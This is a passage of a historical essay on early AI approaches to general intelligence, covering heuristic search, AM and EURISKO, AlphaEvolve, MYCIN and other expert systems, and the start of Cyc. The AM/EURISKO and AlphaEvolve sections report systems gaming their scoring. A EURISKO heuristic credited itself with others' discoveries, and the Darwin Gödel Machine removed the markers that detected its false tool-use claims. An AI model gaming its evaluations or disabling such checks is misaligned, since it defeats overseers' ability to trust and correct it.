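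GPS could use one core to work on many subjects, but it lacked the generality that matters for AGI because it did not work out the states, operators and important differences for itself, as a person meeting an unfamiliar puzzle must. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell increasingly concentrated on overcoming the "limitations and inflexibilities" of these early programs. This work led to Soar, which was intended as a unified theory of the mind. Pennachin and Goertzel write that Soar once seemed aimed at human-level AGI but became a tool for testing narrower theories in cognitive science.

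### Simon's forecasts of 1957

The claim for this route was at its boldest before GPS had a record. Simon gave the speech that Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published, at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages. Simon said the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Their abilities would grow until, "in a visible future", the problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". As Muehlhauser points out, this has no date. Simon's four narrower forecasts do:

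| Forecast for 1967 | By 1967 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Mac Hack, an MIT program, was playing in amateur tournaments | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | No | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and neural networks proved much more famous conjectures in 2026 |
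| Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | Computers had composed music, but without general critical acceptance | Listeners in the 1990s mistook a program's work for Bach's, though it is hard to say when enough critics were persuaded |
| Most theories in psychology are programs, or qualitative statements about programs | No | Still no, though computer models are common in parts of psychology |

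None of Simon's four predictions clearly came true on time. At least two came true later, so he was right that machines could do those things but wrong about when.

The main evidence behind the forecasts did not include problems with vague goals, a weakness that was visible in 1957. Simon distinguished well-structured problems, which known calculations can solve, from ill-structured ones. An ill-structured problem may involve words or symbols instead of numbers, have a vague goal, or have no practical algorithm. Simon's examples included drafting a sick-leave policy and judging a school system, and their vague goals may be the hardest part of them. In the speech, he announced the elements of a theory of how to solve such problems, and his main evidence was the Logic Theorist. But a theorem is an exact goal, and the program could always check whether it had reached it. Simon did warn the audience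 that successful programs were "still very few".

### Deep Blue

Simon's chess forecast came true through a different kind of search. The IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts the two chess programs Simon helped write, which examined a few promising moves as a person would, with more powerful programs that used computing power to make up for a lack of chess knowledge. One of the more powerful programs was Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue.

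Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, but it also needed alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose a program has found a move that leaves it a pawn ahead. It then looks at a second move and finds a reply that would leave it a rook behind. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because the first move is already better. If each position has b legal moves and the program searches d half-moves ahead, looking at the best moves first reduces the number of final positions it examines from b<sup>d</sup> to about 2b<sup>d/2</sup>. With 30 legal moves and a depth of eight half-moves, this is a drop from 656 billion to 1.6 million, and the program still chooses the same move as a full search would.

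This worked because chess has exact rules and a modest branching factor, and because people could write a good formula for scoring positions. Deep Blue's designers tuned theirs with help from grandmasters. The machine could do nothing but play chess, so its victory clearly showed that mastering chess is not sufficient for general intelligence. The victory is weaker evidence about heuristic search as a whole, since Deep Blue did not use the selective, human-like search that Newell and Simon had wanted.

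### Dreyfus's critique

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, had attacked the route more than thirty years earlier in a report for RAND. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found early success followed by unexpected difficulty in each. Dreyfus blamed three human abilities that programs lacked:

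- Fringe consciousness is awareness of things outside the focus of attention. A chess player feels drawn to one part of the board without having counted through all the moves.
- Essence/accident discrimination is the ability to see what matters in a problem before trying out solutions.
- Ambiguity tolerance is the ability to use context to understand a sentence without first listing every possible meaning.

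Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that only two, roughly rote association and simple formal problems, did not require these abilities. He thought progress on the other two, which included complex games and understanding language, would need "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only existing model.

Dreyfus's diagnosis was good. GPS clearly illustrates the second point, because people specified which differences mattered before it began. Dreyfus was also right that success on simple problems was weak evidence about hard ones. But the conclusion about hardware was wrong, since the neural networks that now translate languages and recognise images run on digital computers. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more charitably, noting that "digital computer" often seems to mean one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. Even on this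 reading, chess counts against Dreyfus. In a 1972 book that expanded the report, Dreyfus conceded that only experiment could show how far faster machines and cleverer heuristics would go, but suggested that the limit might be near. In chess the limit was not near, and Deep Blue played far better than the programs of 1972 without anything like fringe consciousness.

AI researchers mostly ignored the report or ridiculed it. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked a later argument that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Robots were playing table tennis by the 1980s. More seriously, Papert objected that when Dreyfus could not imagine how an algorithm could do something, he treated this as a reason to believe that none could. Papert also dismissed Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not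 chess as "muddle". Both objections had merit, and in 1967 Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess. But refuting these errors did not show that heuristic search would lead to general intelligence.

Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but changed his mind when he read the report. He judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and found that the few replies often misrepresented them. This was an overall impression, not a point-by-point argument, and he allowed that hindsight might have influenced him. His judgement seems right for those methods, but not for the report's claims about what computers could ever do.

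### The Lighthill report

The next major critique, by the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, had more effect on funding. Britain's Science Research Council asked Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, to assess the field, and published his report in 1973. He divided the research into three parts: advanced automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and the building of robots, which was meant to connect the other two. He saw value in the first two but thought the third had failed.

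Lighthill's general explanation was the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows far faster, so a method that works on a small example fails on a realistic one. He observed that programs did well where people had supplied detailed knowledge of the subject to guide the search. Chess programs had reached the level of a good amateur this way. He took this as evidence against general-purpose methods, because the knowledge came from people and applied to only one subject.

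John McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Heuristics were a response to it. He also argued that Lighthill's three categories left out AI itself, which studies how to solve problems whether or not the results are useful in industry or resemble a brain. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland also defended basic AI research as worthwhile in its own right. These are good objections to Lighthill's view of what the field was for. They do less to answer his technical argument, because although researchers knew about the explosion, nobody in 1973 had a general way around it.

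One history that Muehlhauser quotes says the Lighthill report led the British government to end support for AI research in all but two universities. A later report led the government to restore the funding in the 1980s. Lighthill's argument showed that programs escaped the combinatorial explosion by using knowledge of the subject, not that the explosion was unavoidable. It left open whether a program could acquire that knowledge itself.

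### Search that learns where to look

Samuel's checkers program had already done this on a small scale in the 1950s by adjusting its own weights. Later researchers wrote programs that searched for new heuristics. Training a neural network to guide the search worked best.

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces two things. One is a probability for each legal move, which lets the program concentrate on a few of them and so reduces the effective branching factor. The other is an estimate of who will win, which lets it stop without playing the game to the end and so reduces the depth. From a position s, the search repeatedly follows the move a with the highest value of

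Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability from the network, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c sets how much the search explores. The search tries moves with a high P early, but the second term shrinks with each try, so it keeps trying a move only if the results are good. After each game of self-play, training adjusts the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves that the search preferred, and the improved network makes the next search better.

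AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero still won their 1,000-game match, with 155 wins and 6 losses. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman compare the patterns in its network to Dreyfus's fringe consciousness, because the network responds to the whole board and suggests moves without searching through lists. If the comparison is right, Dreyfus had identified something useful that conventional programs lacked, and an ordinary digital computer could learn it. People still supplied the rules, which define the states and operators, but they no longer wrote the scoring formula or anything like GPS's table of connections.

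Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, largely by trial and error, to write out long chains of steps before they answer. They often try an approach, find a mistake and go back. This looks like search, but there is usually no explicit tree, and nobody writes a list of operators. The steps are pieces of text, and the model has learned which to try. Adding AlphaZero's kind of search does not always help. When the Chinese company DeepSeek described its R1 model in January 2025, it reported that it had tried this and run into trouble, partly because text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves.

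Developers can train such models most directly on mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is right. For a task like drafting a sick-leave policy, they have to rely on ratings from people or other models, because nobody has written an exact test for a good policy.

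## Programs that discover their own heuristics: AM and EURISKO

The General Problem Solver depended on rules that people wrote for each subject. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, spent about ten years trying to get programs to find such rules themselves. His first program, AM (1976), used a fixed stock of heuristics to discover mathematical concepts. When AM stopped making discoveries, Lenat decided the key problem was finding new heuristics, and he built EURISKO to do it. A program that kept improving its own heuristics would not need people to write them for each new subject. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep".

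### How AM worked

Lenat gave AM 115 concepts, mostly about sets, lists and operations on them, and about 250 heuristics, but no theorem to prove and no fixed goal. Each concept was a record with fields for its definition (a short Lisp program), examples, more general and more special versions, and "worth" (a number between 0 and 1,000).

AM kept an agenda of tasks, such as "fill in examples of Sets", each with the reasons for doing it. It ranked the tasks by their reasons and by the worth of the concepts involved, took the top one, and ran the heuristics that applied. A heuristic could fill in a field of a concept, create a new concept, or add a task to the agenda. A typical run had about 200 tasks and took an hour of processor time, according to *Results* (1978), a chapter of Lenat's account of AM.

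One heuristic said that if a test is rarely true, AM should create more general versions of it. This rule led to numbers:

1. AM looks for examples of Equal, the test of whether two structures are identical. Hardly any of the pairs it tries pass.
2. This meets the heuristic's condition, so the heuristic adds a task to the agenda: find generalisations of Equal.
3. In Lisp, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and the rest of each list is equal too. AM weakens this definition by deleting parts of it. Without the check on the rest, it gets a test for lists with the same first element, which is little use. Without the check on first elements, it gets a test for lists of the same length.
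4. AM stores the second test as a new concept, Same-size.
5. Another operation looks for a standard form that makes structures of the same size identical. It replaces every element with the symbol T, so a collection of three things becomes (T, T, T). Lenat renamed the set of these standard forms "Numbers".

AM then moved on to arithmetic. Joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) gives five Ts, so combining collections became addition. AM reached multiplication in four different ways. Reversing multiplication gave it divisors, and when it sorted numbers by how many divisors they have, the ones with exactly two were the primes. It then conjectured that every number has a single factorisation into primes, and that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742.

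AM only checked examples and could not prove either statement. In the same run, it wrongly concluded that numbers whose product is a perfect square must themselves be squares (2 × 8 = 16 is a counterexample).

Lenat's contribution to AM's results is hard to measure. AM called squaring "Self-Times", and the user added the names "Squaring", "unique factorization theorem" and "Goldbach's conjecture". These names made the output look more like a history of mathematics, though they didn't change what AM had found. The user also supplied efficient methods for square roots, factorisation and divisors when AM's own were too slow. *Results* nevertheless describes AM as working without help, which is hard to reconcile with its own record of the run.

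*Evaluating AM* (1978), another chapter, concedes that AM's best ideas were fully developed only when a person took them over. For example, AM defined the numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number and found a regularity in their prime factors. Lenat worked out a theory of them by hand, and later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915.

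By the end of a run, AM had about 300 concepts. Lenat estimated that about 25 of the new ones were real successes, 100 were acceptable and 60 were worthless. He also tested how much the result depended on his settings. When he gave every starting concept the same worth, AM made much the same discoveries about three times more slowly. When he removed the concept Equal, AM never found numbers.

### The dispute over what made AM work

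In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that the techniques of Lenat's program AM were "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. Their introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprinted under the same title, describes a more general problem. A researcher builds a large program and publishes a theory of how it works. The program's success makes the theory credible, even if the program differs from it in detail, and nobody examines the theory in any other way. This charge was serious for AM because Lenat credited the heuristics with its success but had published them only as English sentences, in which a phrase like "rarely true" could hide a lot of code.

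Lenat replied with John Seely Brown of Xerox in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984). They attributed most of the complaints to misreading or harmless simplification, but accepted that the code "ought to have been provided". Lenat also conceded that he had often coded several of the printed rules together, so AM in a sense had about 150 rules. More importantly, Lenat and Brown admitted that the code behind phrases such as "not often" and "similar to" contained a large amount of heuristic knowledge. This seems to grant the critics' main point, since a reader who had only the English rules could not have known what produced AM's results.

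They attributed AM's success mainly to Lisp. AM made small changes to short Lisp programs, and Lisp can express elementary mathematics so briefly that a small change often gives another meaningful concept, as it did with Equal. Lenat (1983) had already written in *EURISKO* that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke". As AM built on its own results, definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to them rarely produced anything useful.

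### Heuristics that modify heuristics

EURISKO represented each heuristic as a concept, with a worth and a record of its past performance. A rule such as "if an operator has often succeeded, try to generalise it" could therefore apply to other rules, including rules for finding rules.

At first, EURISKO's changes to its heuristics produced terrible results. Each of AM's heuristics consisted of a condition and an action, either of which could run to more than a page of Lisp, and changing this code usually broke it. Lenat gradually divided the heuristics into many small fields, such as a quick test of whether a rule might be relevant and a slower test of whether it really was. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and EURISKO's changes then began to produce usable heuristics.

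In one case, EURISKO tried to generalise a successful heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in its test of relevance. The new version passed the test much more often but was useful no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. It then created several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tried them out, and kept one that prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in the condition of a heuristic.

### The Traveller tournaments

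EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game with a national tournament. Each player designs a fleet of up to 100 spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. A ship has about 50 parameters, including its armour, agility and weapons, so there are far too many possible fleets to try them all. Lenat, who had never played the game, added 146 concepts that described its rules. EURISKO then designed fleets and simulated battles between them, compared each winner with the loser, and turned the differences into design rules. One of these rules was to choose designs that are nearly extreme.

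After 1,300 hours of computing, EURISKO had designed a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's ships and only 5 of the opponent's, but after four exchanges the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. The fleet won the 1981 tournament, and most opponents resigned early.

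The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week in advance. EURISKO's more general heuristics still applied, and the program won again with a new fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat told Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, that he withdrew because the organisers said they would end the tournaments if EURISKO entered and won a third time.

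Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and EURISKO 40 per cent, and said that neither could have won alone. After about every 12 hours of computing, he had reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. The second-placed player in 1981 had a similar though less extreme fleet, so at least one person had found much of the same idea without EURISKO.

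Lenat also acknowledged that most of the program's findings were loopholes. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

EURISKO also found loopholes in its own scoring. One new heuristic quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat saw that whenever another heuristic produced a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could change any part of the program, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat finally had to put some of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

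### Why the discoveries stopped

Johnson reports that after AM's first 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. AM began defining such concepts as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat attributed the decline to AM's heuristics, which he had written for sets and which did not suit numbers. When he added some new ones, the share rose slightly. EURISKO was supposed to supply new heuristics itself, but Lenat later concluded that it had also become less productive, because its supply of rules for making rules was limited too. In 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, it found 11 valuable heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

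By the mid-1980s Lenat had concluded that his programs lacked common-sense knowledge. He argued that people keep having new ideas because they can draw analogies from a vast store of everyday experience. A doctor, for example, might think of surrounding an infection as an army would surround an enemy. In his next project, Cyc, Lenat tried to write this knowledge down.

The two programs give this conclusion little support. Lenat originally gave AM simulated real-world scenarios as a source of intuition, but *Evaluating AM* reports that they showed no value, and he removed them. This was the most direct test he made, though it was small, and a much larger store of knowledge might have done better. Lenat thought the absence of common sense had helped EURISKO in Traveller, since it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like. He also had other explanations for EURISKO's poor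 results in mathematics: people had already explored the field thoroughly, or he had represented it too rigidly. He never compared EURISKO with a version that had a large store of everyday facts.

Poor evaluation explains the pattern at least as well. In Traveller, a simulated battle decided which fleet was better. EURISKO also did well at designing computer chips, where it could work out what a new device would do. In mathematics, the programs relied on hand-written heuristics to judge whether a concept was interesting, and these were unreliable. For example, AM sometimes composed the operation Compose with itself, and then did the same with the result. But Traveller and chip design were also much less explored than elementary mathematics, so we can't use these cases to separate the two explanations.

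Lenat did not think computing power was the main limit on AM, and more time alone would not have raised its falling success rate. But cheap computing makes a low success rate tolerable. In chip design, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, which was good enough. Lenat wrote that a rate of one in a billion would have made the task unsuitable for the 1980s.

Lenat did not publish the code for either program, so other researchers could not use it to test these explanations. Haase had to reimplement the work to study it. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, noted that very little later work had built on AM. The code for both programs was found in Stanford's archived files only after Lenat died in 2023.

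### AlphaEvolve and the return of the method

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which also searches by changing programs and testing the results. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve gives a language model some of the best programs so far and prompts it for a change. It runs the changed program, stores it with its score, and repeats. One early result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, from 1969, needed 49.

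AlphaEvolve shares much of Lenat's design, including small changes to working code, automatic tests and a growing store of results to build on. It also has a version of EURISKO's extra step, because the language model can propose changes to the instructions it receives, and AlphaEvolve keeps the ones that help.

The language model replaces the hand-written heuristics that suggested changes. It has learned from a huge amount of code and text which changes are likely to make sense, so the search is no longer limited to programs a few lines long. AlphaEvolve can change files of several hundred lines. The evaluator replaces the heuristics that judged what was interesting. AlphaEvolve's developers found that results became worse if they used only a smaller language model or if they removed the evolving store of programs, so neither the language model nor the store was enough alone.

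This supports Lenat's broader belief that his programs lacked knowledge. It supports his claim about common sense less strongly, because a language model contains a great deal of knowledge about programming and mathematics as well as everyday life, and the technical knowledge is probably more useful for improving an algorithm. AlphaEvolve also attempts less than AM did in one respect, because a person must choose the problem and specify exactly what counts as a better answer, whereas AM chose its own questions.

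Recent systems have also exploited loopholes. Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, found that it would exploit any weakness in an evaluator, so they had to write their evaluators carefully. The Darwin Gödel Machine, another 2025 system, rewrites the code of its own programming agent. In one experiment, its developers rewarded it for no longer falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the developers' code used to detect the false claims.

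## Expert systems: rules from specialists and an inference engine

While Douglas Lenat was trying to get programs to discover heuristics, some of his colleagues at Stanford were getting heuristics by interviewing specialists. They wrote down what the specialists told them as if-then rules, stored the rules in a knowledge base, and had an inference engine apply them. These programs became known as expert systems. Their builders saw the key problem as getting enough specialised knowledge into a machine.

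### The knowledge principle

Edward Feigenbaum led much of this work, and the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007) introduces him as the father of expert systems. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he argued that a program's ability to solve problems comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, and much less from its method of inference. This became known as the knowledge principle. Feigenbaum and two colleagues had given the main argument for it in 1971. People are the best general problem-solvers we know of, but they are weak outside their own specialities, and a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. General methods, such as those of the General Problem Solver, are therefore too weak a basis for expert performance.

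The argument works well for expert performance but less well for general intelligence. A chess master who knows no algebra can still learn it, hold a conversation, and cook dinner.

Feigenbaum's main evidence was DENDRAL, which he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began in 1965. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls it the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general methods. DENDRAL worked out the structure of organic molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into fragments and measures them. It inferred from the data which groups of atoms were probably present, then generated the structures that fitted these constraints. It predicted each structure's spectrum and ranked the structures by how well the predictions matched the real data.

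For one compound with 20 carbon atoms, DENDRAL's knowledge of mass spectrometry left more than 1.25 million candidate structures. When the researchers added data from a second instrument and a simple theory for interpreting it, only the correct structure remained. But DENDRAL matched human experts at interpreting such data only for the few families of molecules its chemists had studied closely.

### How MYCIN reasoned

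MYCIN advised physicians on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, developed it at Stanford in the early 1970s with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 MYCIN had almost 500. Under one rule, if an unidentified organism is rod-shaped, grows in oxygen and is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strong evidence that it belongs to the family that includes *E. coli*.

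The program used backward chaining, which means that it started from a goal and looked for rules that could establish it. A consultation began roughly like this:

1. The goal is to recommend treatment if the patient has an organism that requires it. Is there one?
2. An organism requires treatment if it is causing significant disease. Is this one significant?
3. An organism is probably significant if it comes from a part of the body that is normally sterile. Where did the sample come from?
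4. No rule can supply the answer, so MYCIN asks the physician.

If the physician answers that the site is sterile, MYCIN can conclude that the organism is probably significant and return to the rule that needed that conclusion. It drops a rule as soon as one condition fails, which avoids unnecessary questions. The physician can type "WHY" in response to a question to see the rule MYCIN is evaluating.

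Most of the rules are uncertain, so each has a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). One rule gives a factor of 0.6 to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* if a patient with weakened defences has gram-negative rods in the blood. Another gives it 0.8 if *Pseudomonas* is already a possibility and the patient has a particular kind of skin lesion. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors X and Y, MYCIN combines them as X + Y(1 − X). In this example the result is 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.92. If the physician gives the lesion a certainty of 0.5, MYCIN first reduces the second factor to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the total is 0.76.

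The formula can make weak evidence look strong. Ten rules that contribute 0.3 each bring the total to 0.97, even if they all depend on nearly the same observation. The MYCIN team acknowledged in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book on the project, that their attempt to justify the method with probability theory was flawed. The specialists' numbers combined how likely an infection was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended belief networks, which have a firm basis in probability theory and overcome many of these limitations.

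### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with physicians. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

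| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
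| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but its lead of two ratings out of 80 doesn't show that it was better than the best specialist. The safer conclusion is that it chose drugs about as well as the Stanford specialists. Like MYCIN, the treating physicians never missed a treatable cause, but they were less selective and often prescribed several drugs to achieve this where one or none would have been enough.

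The study was small and tested only part of a physician's work. Someone had already examined the patients, decided which facts mattered and written them down. MYCIN needed a person to do this, so its score is evidence of expertise in choosing drugs and not of a general ability to practise medicine.

### Why clinics did not use it

The team intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped developing its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about test results already on other computers in the same building. Physicians could not enter an important fact until the program asked for it. MYCIN also needed a kind of computer that hospital wards did not have, and it covered too few diseases to justify the cost. Doctors at a teaching hospital could phone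 a specialist instead.

Funding was another problem, because medical agencies wanted a finished product and the team still had research to do. The team had also assumed that doctors would adopt a program that solved a real problem well, which its members later called "naive".

### R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation

R1, later called XCON, reached practical use much more easily. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it for Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold computers in so many combinations of parts that orders often left some out. R1 added any missing parts to a customer's order and worked out how to arrange and connect everything. Unlike MYCIN, it mostly reasoned forwards, from the parts in the order to a complete design.

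By 1986 R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Other companies adopted expert systems too. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year.

R1 saved Digital money but needed more and more maintenance. It had fewer than 1,000 rules in 1980 but more than 6,000 by 1987, and Digital expected to change about half of them every year. New products brought new parts and new restrictions on how they fitted together. The rules also depended on one another, so anyone who changed one had to check what else it affected. Digital eventually reorganised the whole system to make it easier to maintain. A separate inference engine lets engineers add a rule without rewriting the program, but they still have to work out whether the new rule conflicts with any of the thousands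 of others.

### Brittleness

Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail badly on cases just outside those its makers foresaw. John McCarthy, who proposed the Advice Taker, demonstrated it by telling MYCIN that a male patient's sample was amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus. MYCIN accepted this. Its programmers had added a rule that male patients are not pregnant, to stop it looking stupid, but apparently nothing that connected amniotic fluid with pregnancy. That connection is so obvious to physicians that no specialist would have thought to mention it in an interview.

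Rules can also fail because they leave out their reasons. MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, but the rule did not include the reason, which is that the drug can permanently stain developing teeth. A program with only the rule cannot decide, as a doctor who knows the reason can, that stained teeth are better than an untreated infection. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that making this background knowledge explicit would make such systems easier to understand and modify. It would also mean writing down much more knowledge.

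### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Getting knowledge out of specialists was slow, a problem researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Feigenbaum attributed this to experts knowing more than they realize. A knowledge engineer, who turned their knowledge into rules, had to draw it out by going through many specific cases.

PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests, shows how this worked. Its developers took MYCIN's inference engine, removed the rules about infections, and spent less than 50 hours with a lung specialist, who went through 100 cases with them. The specialist was sometimes surprised by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules, and the engineers revised the rules until most of the problems disappeared. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses matched the specialist's about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease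 and how close a match was required.

PUFF's 55 rules took the engineers nearly 20 person-weeks, or about three rules per person each week. Feigenbaum presented this as fast work, and it was, but at that speed a million rules would take one person about 7,000 years.

The MYCIN team tried to do without the knowledge engineer. One program, TEIRESIAS, let a specialist trace a wrong diagnosis back to the faulty rule and correct it. This could help refine an existing knowledge base, but the team judged its attempts to reduce the need for engineers "largely unsuccessful". The team also had no way to get specialists with different concepts to agree, so it put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

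Meta-DENDRAL, a companion to DENDRAL, came closer to a solution by learning rules from data. It searched for rules about where molecules break, using molecules of known structure and their spectra. The results rivalled those of human experts, and for one group of compounds it found new rules that a chemistry journal published. It succeeded in a narrow field with reliable examples and a precise language for describing molecules. MYCIN's developers lacked the resources to try the same approach in medicine.

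### The "AI winter"

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a 1984 panel at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence on whether expectations had risen too far. Drew McDermott, the critic of logic-based AI (not R1's John McDermott), described a worst case. Within five years, the US military's Strategic Computing programme and Japan's Fifth Generation project would fail, companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he thought even a milder version unlikely.

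Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, was more worried. Companies were staffing AI groups with people who had little training in the subject, and he expected disappointed executives to complain to senior government officials. In *Expert Systems* (1986), Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik later compared the unrealistic expectations with actual projects and recommended choosing applications more carefully.

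Much of the bad scenario soon came true. *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, dates the collapse of the Lisp machine market to 1987 and the end of Strategic Computing's new AI spending to 1988. Lisp machines were expensive computers built to run AI programs, and like the Fifth Generation's hardware, they lost out to cheaper general-purpose computers. Their collapse is therefore weak evidence against expert systems themselves, which declined more slowly, into the early 1990s. High maintenance costs and brittleness better explain that decline.

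### Whether expert systems were a route to general intelligence

Most people who built or bought expert systems were not trying to build AGI. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs. The forecasts he examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power instead of progress in expert systems. He warns that the collection is not very diverse, so it may have missed some predictions. But a 1984 *Fortune* article he quotes also expected expert systems to improve on human experts in few applications.

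MYCIN's developers turned its inference engine into a general tool called EMYCIN, which people used for electronics and tax advice as well as medicine. It suited problems in which a program weighs a fixed set of evidence for and against a list of possible answers, but not planning or situations in which new data keep arriving. *Major Lessons from This Work* compares EMYCIN with the General Problem Solver but adds that EMYCIN's generality was meant to be "strongly bounded".

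Some people expected more from expert systems. Schank told the 1984 panel about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies and believed such a system would hold everything a person knew and be "just like a person". Schank replied that nobody knew how to do that yet. The researchers Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert wrote in 1977 that the fundamental problem of understanding intelligence was how to represent large amounts of knowledge so that a program could use it. This was a claim about intelligence in general, but not a claim that solving the problem would be enough for AGI.

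Expert systems could not test the stronger claim, because none of them contained broad knowledge. DuPont's hundred systems covered a hundred specialities, but none could have answered a question outside those specialities. Lenat, later joined by Feigenbaum, thought the remedy was to give machines the common-sense knowledge that specialists take for granted.

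## Cyc: writing down common-sense knowledge by hand

To supply this missing knowledge, Lenat left Stanford in 1984 for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that American companies had set up in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. There he started Cyc, a common-sense knowledge base that people would write by hand. In the mid-1990s the project became a company, Cycorp, which Lenat led until shortly before his death in 2023.

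### The argument for writing it all down

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) begins with McCarthy's statement that extending our understanding of common-sense facts and methods was "the key problem facing artificial intelligence". When specialist knowledge fails, people can fall back on general knowledge or an analogy, but an expert system cannot.

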